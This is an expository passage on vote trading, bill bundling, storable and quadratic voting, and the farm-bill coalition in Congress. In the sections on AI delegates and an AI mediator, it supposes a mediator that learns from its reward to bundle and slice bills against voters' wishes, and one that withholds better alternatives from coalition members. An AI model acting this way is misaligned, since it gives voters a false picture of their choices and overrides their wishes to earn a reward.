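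Casella and Palfrey prove that from any starting point, at least one sequence of trades ends in a stable allocation. If every available trade has some chance of being the next one, trading is certain to end.

The proof gives each voter a score, calculated by multiplying the number of votes she holds on each proposal by its importance to her and adding up the results. In Riker and Brams's example, everyone starts with a score of 18. In each trade, both traders give up a vote on a bill with an importance of 2 and get a vote on a bill with an importance of 4, so both scores rise by 2. By the end, everyone has a score of 22, even though each voter's payoff has fallen from 2 to 0. The number of votes is fixed, so scores can't rise forever, and trades like these have to stop.

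Trades among larger groups are harder to deal with, because a member may accept a lower score in return for what the others do. Casella and Palfrey illustrate this with seven voters and four proposals. Each of the first four voters gains 2 from a different proposal and loses 1 from each of the other three. The remaining three voters favor all four proposals. All four pass by four votes to three, so each of the first four voters ends up with −1.

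Those four then agree to exchange votes so that all the proposals fail, and each of them rises to 0. But voters 1 and 2 can do better by trading their votes back so that their two proposals pass. They get 1 each, and voters 3 and 4 drop to −2. Voters 3 and 4 then trade back as well, all the proposals pass again, and all four voters are at −1.

This is a closer parallel to a comprehensive agreement than the trades between pairs are. All four members gain from the deal, and every trade in it is enforceable, but it still collapses. In this model, a voter can't reverse a trade alone, but two voters can reverse one if they both want to. An enforceable trade between voters 1 and 2 therefore doesn't protect voters 3 and 4, because voters 1 and 2 can agree to cancel it.

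If any group may trade, including the whole committee, stable outcomes are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If everybody preferred another outcome, they could all trade their way to it. Riker and Brams's ending, with 0 for everyone, is therefore stable only as long as trades are limited to pairs. If all three could trade together, they would return to the start and get 2 each. The pairs would then have the same reasons to trade as before.

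A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be very unequal. As Casella and Macé note, trading in that example can also end for good if voters 2 and 3 make both of their deals with each other, which gives them 5 each and leaves voter 1 with −8. Voters 1 and 2, a majority, would both do better if X passed as well, with −5 and 7. But they can't pass it, because voter 2 has already traded away her vote on X and voter 3 holds two of the three votes on it.

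An enforceable trade can therefore protect a coalition against outbidding as well as reneging, at least for the votes already traded. This would not make the coalition durable, because each new set of bills comes with new ballots, and Voter 1 can start making offers for them as soon as they arrive.

### Traders who look ahead

Voter 2 in the five-voter example would not have started trading if she had known how it would end. Yet Casella and Palfrey found that thinking ahead can lead to worse results. The traders they call far-sighted, who compare their present position with the end of the whole sequence of trades, may have no stable allocation within reach.

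The example has five voters and two proposals. At the start, only the second proposal passes. Voters 1 and 3 can trade so that only the first passes, which both of them prefer. Voters 2 and 4 can then trade to restore the original result. Short-sighted voters make both trades and stop. If the voters are far-sighted, voters 1 and 3 can expect to lose whatever they gain by trading, but by not trading they pass up a deal that would benefit them both as things stand. Neither the starting point nor the result of their trade is stable.

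Far-sighted voters also can't reach a Condorcet winner by trading. The only possible Condorcet winner is the outcome they would get without trading, and nobody who looks ahead would go through a series of trades to end up with what they already had.

These results don't prove that far-sighted voters would trade endlessly. In other examples, they can reach a stable allocation. The conclusions also depend on this particular definition of looking ahead, and Casella and Macé call for work on others. But a stable allocation is no longer guaranteed when voters are far-sighted, so Tullock's second claim loses the support that the short-sighted model gave it.

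### Vote trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the short-sighted theory on 85 university students in a laboratory study also called *Trading Votes for Votes*. The students formed committees of five, which voted on either two or three proposals. Each student's screen showed what every proposal was worth to every member, who held which votes, and what would happen if the vote took place immediately.

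A student could post an offer to exchange one vote for another. If someone accepted, the screen showed the effect of a trade with that person, and the student who made the offer could still refuse. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, plus ten seconds after each trade. The computer then cast everyone's votes according to their preferences, so nobody could renege.

Committees made between two and three trades on average. The final allocation was stable in 76 per cent of the rounds with two proposals and 64 per cent of those with three, or just over two thirds overall. More than 80 per cent of final allocations were either stable or one trade away from stability. Casella and Palfrey also simulated 5,000 groups trading at random for each of the three versions of the game, and the students came closer to stability than the simulated groups in every version. The students' average vote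 holdings also changed in the predicted direction wherever the theory predicted a gain or loss.

The individual trades fitted the theory less well, and many did not change the result. Students collected extra votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when they were already winning, perhaps to guard against what others might do next. This was caution rather than far-sightedness, which the data clearly ruled out. The published version, *Trading Votes for Votes* (2021), also reports more support for the predicted end points than for the steps in between.

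The experiment is fair evidence that people tend to keep trading until no profitable trades remain when they can see everyone's preferences and nobody can cheat. It provides little evidence about whether a coalition would last, since every round began with fresh ballots and the same values as before.

### How often a trade helps the group

Vote trading can reach a stable outcome without making the group better off. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, estimates how often a trade between two voters raises a committee's expected total payoff. In his main model, eleven voters face two issues. They know how preferences are spread across the population but not what their trading partner wants, so they may trade with someone who already agrees with them. They assume that no one else will trade. Trading partners always vote as agreed.

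For a more realistic case, Jones used answers from a large survey of American voters about government action on inequality and the general level of regulation. In this case, about 38.5 per cent of the trades that voters would offer help the committee as a whole. The rest harm everyone else more than they help the traders.

In his artificial examples, the share is about 95 per cent when half the voters strongly oppose each proposal and the other half barely support it. When opinion is evenly divided, it is 24.5 per cent if most people don't care much and zero if most people care a lot. These results are consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's view that trading is useful where one side cares much more than the other. They also fit Charroin and Vanberg's simulations, in which supporters and opponents cared equally on average and trading reduced the payoff from majority rule.

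These percentages count trades and don't measure how much is gained or lost in each one, so they can't show the total effect. The advantage in the 95 per cent case also shrinks when everyone is allowed to trade, because any single trade is then less likely to decide the result. Jones finds that the trades that help the group are also the ones that help the traders most, so voters who traded only for large gains would do less harm. But an AI delegate told to do its best for one principal would have no reason to pass up the small gains.

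### What far-sighted delegates would change

The students in the laboratory were not far-sighted, and most committees chose to stop after a few trades. AI delegates could work out many possible responses before making an offer, and they could finish a long series of trades in seconds. Both differences matter, but neither clearly makes a durable coalition more likely.

Speed makes it more likely that trading will reach a stopping point before the vote, but it doesn't determine which one. In the six-bill example, voters 2 and 3 can lock in 5 each if they exchange their votes first. Until they do, voter 1 can make voter 2 a better offer: her votes on Y and W in return for voter 2's vote on Z. Then X, T and V would pass, voter 2 would have 8, and voter 1 would have 1 instead of −8. Voter 3 would have −6 and a strong reason to improve on that offer. Delegates for all three would be under pressure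 both to sign quickly and to wait for a better bid.

Far-sighted voters can make concessions that look generous. Casella and Macé describe a model by Rafael Hortala-Vallve in which three far-sighted legislators decide two issues. One of them supports a measure he dislikes, and gets nothing in return, to prevent both measures from passing. A far-sighted delegate for C might likewise vote for A's project without being asked. C would lose 2 but avoid losing 4 to an alliance of A and B. Because there would be no binding agreement, the arrangement would last only as long as C's delegate expected something worse without it.

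Foresight is also not enough to prevent the losses in Riker and Brams's example. All three delegates could see that if they kept trading in turn without limit, each would drop from 2 to 0. But any two would also see that they could get 5 each by excluding the third. To keep 2 each, all three would have to sign a single agreement that bans side deals and doesn't let any delegate release another from it.

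The comprehensive package needs the same kind of contract. If A and B each sign a separate agreement with C, they can still look for ways to drop C's project once those agreements expire. If all three sign a single agreement and only unanimous consent can change it, A and B cannot drop C on their own. Casella and Palfrey's model does not allow such contracts, since the holder of a vote can always trade it again. They leave open whether limits on retrading would help trading settle down. Such limits would protect a package with something for everyone, but they would equally protect a deal between A and B at C's expense.

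## Packages written by one drafter: how bundling can defeat the majority on every issue

With dozens of proposals and millions of principals, a party or an AI mediator would probably draft the comprehensive package, collecting everyone's preferences and putting a finished text to the vote. A good drafter could find bargains that the voters would miss. But people who can only accept or reject a package will accept anything they prefer to the alternative, which gives the drafter a lot of freedom over what else to include.

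### A majority for the whole and against every part

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Every proposal matters equally to every voter, so a voter accepts a bundle if they like most of the proposals in it.

| Voter | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | All three as a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
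| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails 3–2 | Fails 3–2 | Fails 3–2 | Passes 3–2 |

The majority opposes each proposal, yet the bundle passes. If a voter gains 1 for each proposal that goes their way and loses 1 for each that doesn't, the bundle gives voters 3, 4 and 5 a net gain of 1 each, while the other two lose 3 each. A bundle can't pass if fewer than a quarter of all the opinions in the table are favourable, because it needs the support of more than half the voters, and each of them has to like at least half of it.

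Voters 3, 4 and 5 could have made the same deal without a drafter. But a drafter can also add something that nobody would have traded for. Casella and Macé point out that a bundle with majority support will still pass if the drafter adds an item that every voter slightly dislikes. In the example of the three regions, A and B each gain 3 if both of their public works projects are built. A drafter who puts the two projects in one bill can add a subsidy for her own backers that costs every region 2. A and B still vote for the bill because each still gains 1 overall, and C's loss rises from 4 to 6.

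Requiring unanimity limits how much a drafter can add to a package, but the drafter can still include provisions that every region opposes. The comprehensive package is worth 1 to each of the three regions, so a drafter could add a subsidy that costs each region 0.9, and all three would still prefer the package to nothing.

### Cutting policies into pieces

A drafter has even more power if she can split policies as well as combine them. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) models a proposer who has no vote and wants to pass as much of her programme as possible. She can put any fraction of a policy into any bill, and half a policy is worth half as much to each voter as the whole.

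The main example has three voters and three policies, on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the others. If the proposer introduces the policies separately, each one fails by two votes to one. If she puts all three in one bill, every voter loses 1, so they all reject it. She can pass two by bundling them, but the third still fails on its own.

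She can get everything by writing three bills, each made of two half-policies.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education and half of gun control | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of education and half of taxes | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of gun control and half of taxes | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

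The voters have now enacted a programme that they would have rejected unanimously as a single bill. Knowing all the bills in advance doesn't help them. Nothing follows the last bill, so everyone votes on its merits. The vote on the second bill therefore can't influence the third, and the vote on the first can't influence the second or third. Voter 1 gains 0.5 by supporting the first bill, whatever happens to the others. The voters could agree to reject all three, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. The result resembles Riker and Brams's paradox, except that here the drafter has arranged it on purpose.

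Câmara and Eguia prove that under majority rule, if the proposer's full programme would fail as one bill but some smaller bill could pass, a majority of voters ends up no better off than if nothing had passed. This is because if a majority were strictly better off, the proposer could add more of what she wanted until they weren't.

They suggest two protections, requiring unanimity or allowing the proposer only one bill. Either one makes every voter at least as well off if all voters rank the policies and the status quo in the same order. The three voters in the example don't. Unanimity still protects them, because two voters together lose more from each policy than the third gains, so any bill made from these policies would leave someone worse off. The one-bill limit is less reliable. The proposer could write a bill with the full education and gun control policies and half of the tax policy.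 Voters 1 and 2 would break even, which in this model is enough for a yes vote, and voter 3 would lose 2.5.

### How often a hostile drafter can win

These examples use preferences chosen to make the point. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) examines how often a drafter could do this when voters have ordinary preferences. In its model, voters decide on a set of yes-or-no issues. Each issue is worth 1 to a voter who gets their way and −1 to one who doesn't, and voters vote sincerely on each bundle. The drafter has no vote, knows what every voter wants, and wants the opposite of the majority on every issue.

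Bundling does little harm when nobody manipulates it. Even if each preference is a coin flip, a random bundle is slightly more likely to pass when it is good for the group, so voting on it has a small positive value. On a scale where 1 means that everyone gets their way on every issue, this value averages about 2/(π√(*nm*)) for *n* voters and *m* issues. With 101 of each, that is 0.006, compared with about 0.08 for separate votes, so bundling loses most of the benefit of voting. Splitting the issues at random into *k* bundles multiplies the value of the bundled vote by roughly √*k*.

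Larger groups and longer lists also make the result more sensitive to how the drafter divides the issues. Jones and colleagues took random preferences and split one bundle into two at random. With 11 voters and 11 issues, the split reversed the decision on every issue in about 3 per cent of cases. With 1,001 of each, it did so in almost 9 per cent.

A drafter who chooses the bundles deliberately can defeat the majority on far more issues. When preferences on 13 issues were random, some way of bundling them almost always defeated the majority on more than two thirds, and in the most extreme case on 12. Jones and colleagues also tested real opinions, using a 2020 survey of American voters. They assembled 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and checked every possible way of bundling 11 issues, including immigration, gun control and health spending.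 The drafter could defeat the majority on more than half the issues in all 1,000 committees, and usually on seven or eight.

Jones and Christakis (2025), in *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*, describe a worst case in which a drafter packaged proposals into three bills and the committee rejected ten proposals that most of its members supported. The committee got its way only on free trade agreements. Jones and Christakis compare the drafter, who divides up issues, to politicians who gerrymander by drawing electoral districts so that the other side wastes its votes.

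The survey results probably overstate the danger somewhat. Jones and colleagues dropped the four issues with the most agreement, and close majorities are easier to defeat. They also dropped everyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11 issues, which left 844 people out of about 8,300. According to a theorem by Carl Wagner, a package of the majority's positions can't lose if the majorities average at least three quarters of voters across the issues.

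The assumption that all issues matter equally is more serious, because it removes any reason to trade votes and prevents the model from distinguishing a harmful package from a good one. The three regions' comprehensive package would get the worst possible score for respecting the majority's wishes because it passes three projects that a majority opposes, yet every region prefers it to the issue-by-issue outcome. Overriding the majority on every issue is a sign of manipulation only if the people who lost didn't get something they cared about more.

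### An AI mediator drafting for millions

A hostile drafter needs to know what every voter wants. Committee chairs in Congress know this only roughly, but delegates would have to tell an AI mediator their principals' preferences before it could write a fair comprehensive package, and the same information could be used to write a manipulative one.

If the mediator's developers rewarded it for the number of proposals it got through, it would have the same goal as Câmara and Eguia's proposer, who values all her policies equally and wants to pass as many as she can. It might then learn to add unwanted items and divide policies among bills because more proposals passed that way, even if it wasn't hostile and had no political aims.

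High approval wouldn't show that the package was sound. Suppose that 90 per cent of voters accept a package of 21 items, and each of them likes 11 of the items and dislikes 10. The other 10 per cent dislike everything. If the likes are spread evenly across the items, only 47 per cent of voters like any given item.

Alon and colleagues proved that finding bundles that pass a drafter's whole programme is computationally very difficult in some cases but easy in typical ones. Suppose each voter independently has the same chance of agreeing with the drafter on each issue. If that chance is at least one half and there are many issues, a set of bundles that passes everything almost always exists, and a computer can find it quickly. If the chance is below one half and there are many voters, the drafter almost certainly can't pass even one item.

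The 50 per cent threshold guards against a mediator with unpopular aims only if voters form their opinions independently and care equally about every issue. In the five-voter example, everything passed although only 40 per cent of the opinions were favourable. Similarly, the three regions would all accept the full set of projects, although each wants only one in three. A divided public has blocs with similar opinions and cares much more about some issues than others, so the threshold would be a poor safeguard.

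People may be harder to win over than the voters in these models. *All or Nothing*, a survey experiment using three real ballot measures from 2022, found a negativity bias in how voters judge measures with several provisions. Combining climate policies with other policies can also reduce public support, according to a UC Santa Barbara report on research led by Renae Marshall. A delegate that only added up its principal's gains and losses would lack this resistance and would accept packages the principal might have turned down.

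### Counter-proposals

Delegates could protect their principals better if they could propose packages of their own. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, show that when issues matter equally, there is always an alternative package that follows the majority on more than half the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. A package here says yes or no on every issue, and a voter supports it if they agree with most of its decisions. Their algorithm finds such a package quickly even when there are many issues.

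Suppose five voters consider three proposals. Two voters favour all three, and each of the others favours only one, a different one in each case. Every proposal has a majority of three to two, but a package that passes all three loses because three voters dislike most of it. A delegate could instead propose passing the first two and rejecting the third. This package wins by four to one because four voters agree with at least two of its three decisions, but it still overrides the majority on the third proposal. With more issues, it can be very hard to find the winning package that departs least from the majority's choices.

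A counter-proposal would also defeat Câmara and Eguia's proposer. After her three bills passed, any delegate could propose repealing all of them together, and all three voters would agree because each one's payoff would rise from −1 to 0. Delegates could also keep the bills from passing by signing a binding agreement beforehand to reject them.

However, the right to make counter-proposals would also let A and B drop C's project from the comprehensive package. A mediator with sole control over what comes to a vote could keep a coalition together by never offering its members an alternative. The coalition would then last only as long as the mediator wanted it to, and its members could not tell whether a better package existed.

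### Separate votes and single-subject rules

The most direct remedy is to vote on each part of a package separately. In many legislatures, a member can request this, which is called dividing the question. If it happened automatically, neither bundling nor slicing would work. For example, half of the education policy would fail by two votes to one, just as the whole policy does.

Dividing a package into only a few parts does not guarantee that the majority prevails on each issue. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters and 21 proposals, 11 of which have majority support. If those 11 go in one bill and the other 10 in a second, the first bill gets only 2 votes and fails, while the second gets 10 votes and passes.

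Full division also has a drawback. It rules out a comprehensive package, so the three regions would go back to 0 each instead of 1. Separate votes can also pass a set of proposals that leaves everyone worse off. Casella and Macé mention an example by Joseph Kadane in which each proposal has majority support but seriously harms one opponent. If each of three regions loses 5 from a different proposal and gains 2 from each of the other two, all three proposals pass separately and every region ends up with −1. All three regions would reject the full set in a single vote.

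Separate votes work badly when the issues depend on each other. A legislature might vote to hire more teachers and then refuse to raise the taxes needed to pay them. *A problem with referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that separate votes on linked issues can produce a result that everyone likes less than every other possible result. It finds that voting on the issues in sequence, or letting voters trade, prevents this. In *Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion*, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues argue that people may reject a policy that would benefit society overall because they tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and that combining related bills can help such policies pass.

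Single-subject rules, which many US states apply to laws or ballot measures, are a compromise that allows a bill to have many provisions as long as they all concern one subject. Jones and Christakis recommend something similar for Congress. They objected to Donald Trump's plan to combine immigration, energy and taxes in one bill, and argued that each subject already gave legislators plenty to bargain over.

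Such rules depend heavily on what counts as one subject. Buchanan and Tullock's township could put repairs to eleven roads in one bill without breaking the rule, and the three regions could do the same with their public works. The rule would forbid a package that gave one group a tax cut and another group a new immigration policy, even though people who disagree about what matters most have the most to gain from that kind of exchange. It also restricts drafters more than traders, because two legislators can still promise to support each other's separate bills.

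Voters can also take an issue out of a party's package by putting it on the ballot. Besley and Coate argue in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens Initiatives* that this brings policy closer to what the majority wants on that issue. But an initiative also has a drafter, who may include several provisions in it.

### Letting voters shift their own votes

None of these remedies measures how much people care. Asking people wouldn't work, as Jones notes, because everyone has an incentive to say that every issue is extremely important. Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, avoid this problem by giving each voter a fixed number of votes to spread over several decisions, so casting more on one issue leaves fewer for the others.

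Suppose each of the three regions has three votes and puts them all on its own project. Each project passes 3–0, and every region gets 1. This is the same result as the comprehensive package, but nobody has made a promise or written a bundle. No region can do better by changing its own votes. A could put all three votes against B's project, but this would only produce a tie and leave A with no votes for its own project.

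Storable votes can also leave everyone worse off. Câmara and Eguia's three voters each gain 3 from a different policy and lose 2 from each of the other two. If each voter puts all their votes on the policy they favor, all three policies would pass and everyone would end up with −1, because the votes show which issue matters most to each voter but not by how much.

Quadratic voting can show this because the cost of votes on an issue is the square of their number. In an example from *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), casting 4 votes for one proposal, 3 against another and 1 for a third costs 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 units. Some versions charge money, while others give voters a fixed budget of credits that have no other use.

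Quadratic voting gives the better result both for the regions and for Câmara and Eguia's voters. If each region has 33 credits, it can vote in proportion to how much it cares, casting 5 votes for its own project and 2 against each of the others. Every project then passes by 5 to 4. With 17 credits each, Câmara and Eguia's voters could also vote in proportion to how much they care, casting 3 votes for one policy and 2 against each of the others. Every policy would then fail by 4 to 3.

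Casella and Macé explain that people will vote in proportion to how much they care if they believe that each additional vote has the same effect on every issue. That belief isn't strictly true, but they think voters may not notice. AI delegates probably would notice. If A's delegate knew how the others would vote, it could cast just 4.1 votes for A's project and 3.1 against B's. This would cost about 26 credits, pass A's project, defeat B's, and raise A's payoff from 1 to 3. Keeping everyone's votes secret until voting ends would make this harder.

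The best evidence on how both systems might work in practice comes from an experiment by Casella and Luis Sanchez, which Casella and Macé describe. About 600 Californians voted online on four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was. One group had an ordinary vote on each proposition plus one extra vote to use on any of them. The other group used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which each person could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three of 1.2, two of 1.5 or one of 2.

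Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections for each system by resampling the answers. The minority won at least one proposition in 30 to 40 per cent of them. Both systems achieved 80 to 99 per cent of the possible gain in welfare, measured by the importance points. Ordinary majority voting achieved 72 to 95 per cent, so the improvement was often modest. Quadratic voting usually did better than storable votes, but it let the minority win too often when majority voting was working well. Each participant voted only once and nobody could bargain, so the experiment doesn't show how delegates would behave.

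In both systems, voters in effect trade with themselves, so they don't need a partner who might renege or accept a better offer. Even a minority that would otherwise lose on every issue, and so has nothing to offer a trading partner, can sometimes win on one issue by putting all its votes there.

Coalitions could still form, because voters who coordinate can do better than voters who act alone. In the storable votes example, A and B could each keep one vote for their own project and use two against C's. If C had put all its votes on its own project, it would lose 4 to 3, and A and B would get 3 each. Quadratic voting even rewards coordination between people who already agree. Suppose two voters agree on two issues, but each spends 4 credits on a different one, so each issue gets 2 votes. If each voter spent 1 credit on each issue instead, the totals would be the same, and each voter would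 save 2 credits. Delegates could easily find such partners among millions of people, and would need to trust them only until the votes were cast.

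## Farm subsidies and food stamps: a trade in the US Congress that lasted for decades

The US Congress kept one vote trade going for about half a century, although coalitions built on such trades are in theory fragile. Members from farming areas voted to help poor families buy food, and in return members from cities voted to support crop prices and farm incomes. The trade broke down in the House of Representatives in 2013, recovered the next year, and suffered worse damage in 2025.

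Since 1973 both halves of the trade have been in the farm bill, a law that Congress normally renews about every five years. *History and the 2024 House Farm Bill* (Coppess, 2024) shows how little the two groups of beneficiaries have in common. Fewer than 500,000 farms received government payments, according to the 2022 farm census, while more than 40 million people a month received food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Commercial farm households had a median income of nearly $180,000, but a family of four could get SNAP only if it earned less than about $40,500. In early 2024 the Congressional Budget Office expected SNAP to cost $1.15 trillion over ten years, four times as much as farm payments, crop insurance and conservation combined.

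### How the trade began

The farm side was also a coalition, made up of growers of different crops who joined forces in the 1920s and won the first farm bill in 1933. Coppess recounts how southern cotton and midwestern corn interests fell out in the 1950s. Southern members wanted high, fixed support prices and opposed the Soil Bank, a conservation programme meant to reduce crop surpluses. Congress created the Soil Bank anyway in 1956, and the southerners undermined it by cutting its funding in later spending bills. In 1962 the House voted down a farm bill for the first time.

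Southerners on the House Agriculture Committee had also repeatedly blocked food stamp bills, and supporters of food aid were increasingly ready to retaliate. By 1964 each side needed the other, and the House passed new cotton and wheat policies only after its leaders paired them with votes on the Food Stamp Act. President Lyndon Johnson responded to both votes in a single *Statement by the President following House Action*, in which he predicted that the farm bill would prevent severe economic difficulties in wheat-growing areas.

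Ferejohn's *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* (1986) found plenty of anecdotal evidence that urban and rural Democrats deliberately traded votes on food stamps and farm subsidies. A wide range of members of Congress agreed that the two groups had struck deals at critical points.

In 1964 the two sides still had to trust each other because they were voting on separate bills. In 1973 Congress put food stamps into the farm bill, so nobody could take the subsidies and then vote against the food aid. That bill became law less than three months after its introduction, faster than any other farm bill in six decades, according to *Farm Bills* (Monke, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history. Robert Dole, the Kansas Republican who helped put the coalition together, later told the farm news service Agri-Pulse that it had worked for both farmers and people who needed food.

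A single bill doesn't prevent every kind of reneging. As the Soil Bank's opponents had shown, Congress can pass a programme and then withhold money from it. The farm bill also expires, so the two sides have to agree again every few years.

### The House splits the bill

The table gives some of the main House votes. The votes from 2008 to 2018 come from Monke's history, the 1977 vote from Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 438*, and the 2026 vote from the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7567* (2026).

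| Year | Bill | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Farm bill | Passed 294–114 |
| 2008 | Final farm bill | Passed 318–106 |
| 2013 | Farm bill with food aid | Failed 195–234 |
| 2013 | Farm programmes alone | Passed 216–208 |
| 2013 | Food aid alone | Passed 217–210 |
| 2014 | Final farm bill, reunited | Passed 251–166 |
| 2018 | Farm bill, first attempt | Failed 198–213 |
| 2018 | Farm bill, second attempt | Passed 213–211 |
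| 2018 | Final farm bill, after talks with the Senate | Passed 369–47 |
| 2026 | Farm bill | Passed 224–200 |

Before 2013, the House had never defeated a farm bill backed by the combined coalition. That year's bill failed after a bitter dispute over an amendment to cut SNAP. Republican leaders then passed the farm and food programmes as two separate bills, with the parties on opposite sides. A study of the negotiations by Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, describes members who wanted to cut both programmes for the poor and farm subsidies, which they saw as corporate welfare. It also describes the Midwest and the South competing again over a shrinking farm budget.

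The split lasted only a few months. The House recombined its two bills to negotiate with the Senate, which had passed a single bill by 66–27, and the combined version became law in February 2014. In 2018, the House passed a bill without a single Democratic vote, the Senate passed its own by 86–11, and the two chambers agreed on a compromise that both parties supported. House Republicans were unable to get their one-sided bills enacted in either case.

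### The 2025 budget law and the 2026 deadlock

In 2025 Republicans got around this by putting cuts to SNAP and an increase in farm support into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which they passed through a budget procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Democrats put the SNAP cuts at nearly $187 billion. Republicans contest the figure and say the changes correct cost overruns from the pandemic, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress.

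The law also requires states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if they make errors in more than 6 per cent of payments. This rule became the main obstacle to a new farm bill. The House passed its version on 30 April 2026, with 14 Democrats joining the Republicans, according to NOTUS's *The House Passed Its Farm Bill After a Republican Schism*. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, said in *Congresswoman McCollum Votes No on 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) that she opposed the bill because it kept the 2025 cuts.

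The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected its own version by 11 votes to 10 in August. Two Republicans missed the vote, as Koons (2026) explains in *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*. The chairman, John Boozman, had offered to delay the new charge to states by one year, but Democrats wanted two. The committee approved a bill along party lines in September, two weeks before the old law expired.

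According to Moynihan (2026), in *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*, the farm bill still needed 60 votes in the Senate at the end of November, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Some Democrats wanted to wait until then, and others were willing to vote for the bill if the Trump administration let stalled clean energy projects go ahead. Congress still had not passed it on 4 December (Wyant, 2026, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*).

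### Repeated dealing

Ferejohn argued that calling the food stamp deal a logroll doesn't explain it. If members needed to trade votes to pass the package, a majority must have preferred some other package, and a good explanation has to show why that majority never passed the one it preferred.

Members may have kept their promises because they would need each other again. In Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden's model, legislators who vote on one another's projects session after session keep their promises for this reason. The example of the three regions and their public works projects shows how patient legislators have to be for this to work.

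Suppose A and B have new projects every year and will never trade again if either breaks the deal. A gets 3 each year by keeping the deal. If A takes B's vote and then votes against B's project, it gets 5 this year and 0 in every later year. Let *δ* be the weight A gives to a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. Keeping the deal is then worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *δ*). This is at least 5 if *δ* is at least 0.4, so A keeps the deal in that case.

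The threshold is the cost of the partner's project divided by the value of one's own, here 2 divided by 5. If each region's own project were worth only 3, *δ* would have to be at least two thirds. The same minimum would apply if the projects were worth 5 but B punished A by refusing to trade for just one year, because A would then compare 3 + 3*δ* with 5.

The weight a member gives the next farm bill depends on her patience and on the chance that the partnership can continue until then. Farm bills come about five years apart, so if she discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, patience alone gives the next one a weight of about 0.77. But she might lose her seat before then, or her partners might no longer need her. If the chance that the partnership can continue is below about 52 per cent, the weight falls below 0.4 and she does better by reneging.

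This handles reneging but not outbidding. C can still offer A its vote in return for A's vote against B's project, and if C repeats the offer every year, A would get 5 a year instead of 3. B can threaten never to vote for A's projects again, but A no longer needs B's votes. Patience doesn't make A more loyal, since C's offer is better every year. A might still refuse if it expected B and C to join forces next year and leave it with −4 a year, but that depends on what C would do, and C is not part of A's deal with B.

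The 2025 law looks a lot like C's offer, if A is the farm members, B is the urban members, and C is the group that would rather spend less on both. Farm members got more support with their own party's votes, and the urban members' programme was cut. It is harder to call this reneging, since the 2018 farm bill's original term had already run out. The Democrats' refusal to pass a new farm bill in 2026 resembles the punishment in the repeated game, but it was weaker. In the example, A gets nothing after breaking the deal, whereas farmers already had the 2025 increase.

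### Who controls the agenda

Weingast and Marshall thought repeated dealing was too weak to support many of the trades legislators want to make. One member might want a dam and another a regulatory agency. Once the dam exists, nobody is likely to tear it down, but the agency needs money and political support every year, so the member who got the dam could easily help abolish the agency later. Neither member can foresee every bill that might affect the agency, so they could not write a complete contract even if someone would enforce it.

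Weingast and Marshall argue that legislators trade influence instead of individual votes. Each committee has the main say over bills on its subject. Members seek seats on the committees that matter most to their voters, and in return give up influence over other subjects. Seniority rules help them keep their seats. Someone who wants to abolish an agency then has to get a bill past the committee that protects it. The committee can also keep a rival offer from coming to a vote, so this system protects a deal against outbidding as well as reneging.

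The farm deal had this kind of protection. Agri-Pulse points out that the agriculture committees were responsible for both food stamps and farm support, which gave farm groups a stake in both. Other committees could also help protect the deal. In June 2013 Marlin Stutzman, a Republican farmer from Indiana, asked the House Rules Committee for a vote on dividing the farm bill. The committee refused, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2013) that took Stutzman's side.

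A few weeks later the House divided the bill anyway. Its Republican leaders had decided that two bills were easier to pass than one, and the Rules Committee generally does what the majority's leaders want. Control of the agenda therefore protected the deal only while those leaders wanted to keep the deal.

The Senate's 60-vote rule was probably a stronger protection. In 2013 and 2018, the House passed bills written by one party, but the final laws had broad support from both parties. The cuts became law in 2025, when reconciliation let the Senate pass them without 60 votes. This is only one case, and much else changed over those years, including the distance between the parties. But the timing fits the Senate's rule better than it fits a change in how often members dealt with each other.

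The bargaining also depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. Monke explains that each farm bill suspends farm laws from 1938 and 1949, which would take effect again if the suspension expired. This used to press everyone to agree by a deadline, but Congress now often extends the existing law. On food aid, doing nothing in 2026 favoured the Republicans. Boozman warned that if the bill failed, states with high error rates would start paying the following year.

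### Coalitions that include nearly everyone

The big majorities for farm bills are hard to explain if members want to share the benefits with as few others as possible. In *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979), Barry Weingast argued that legislators might prefer a rule of sharing benefits with everyone, because they don't know in advance whether they will be in the winning majority.

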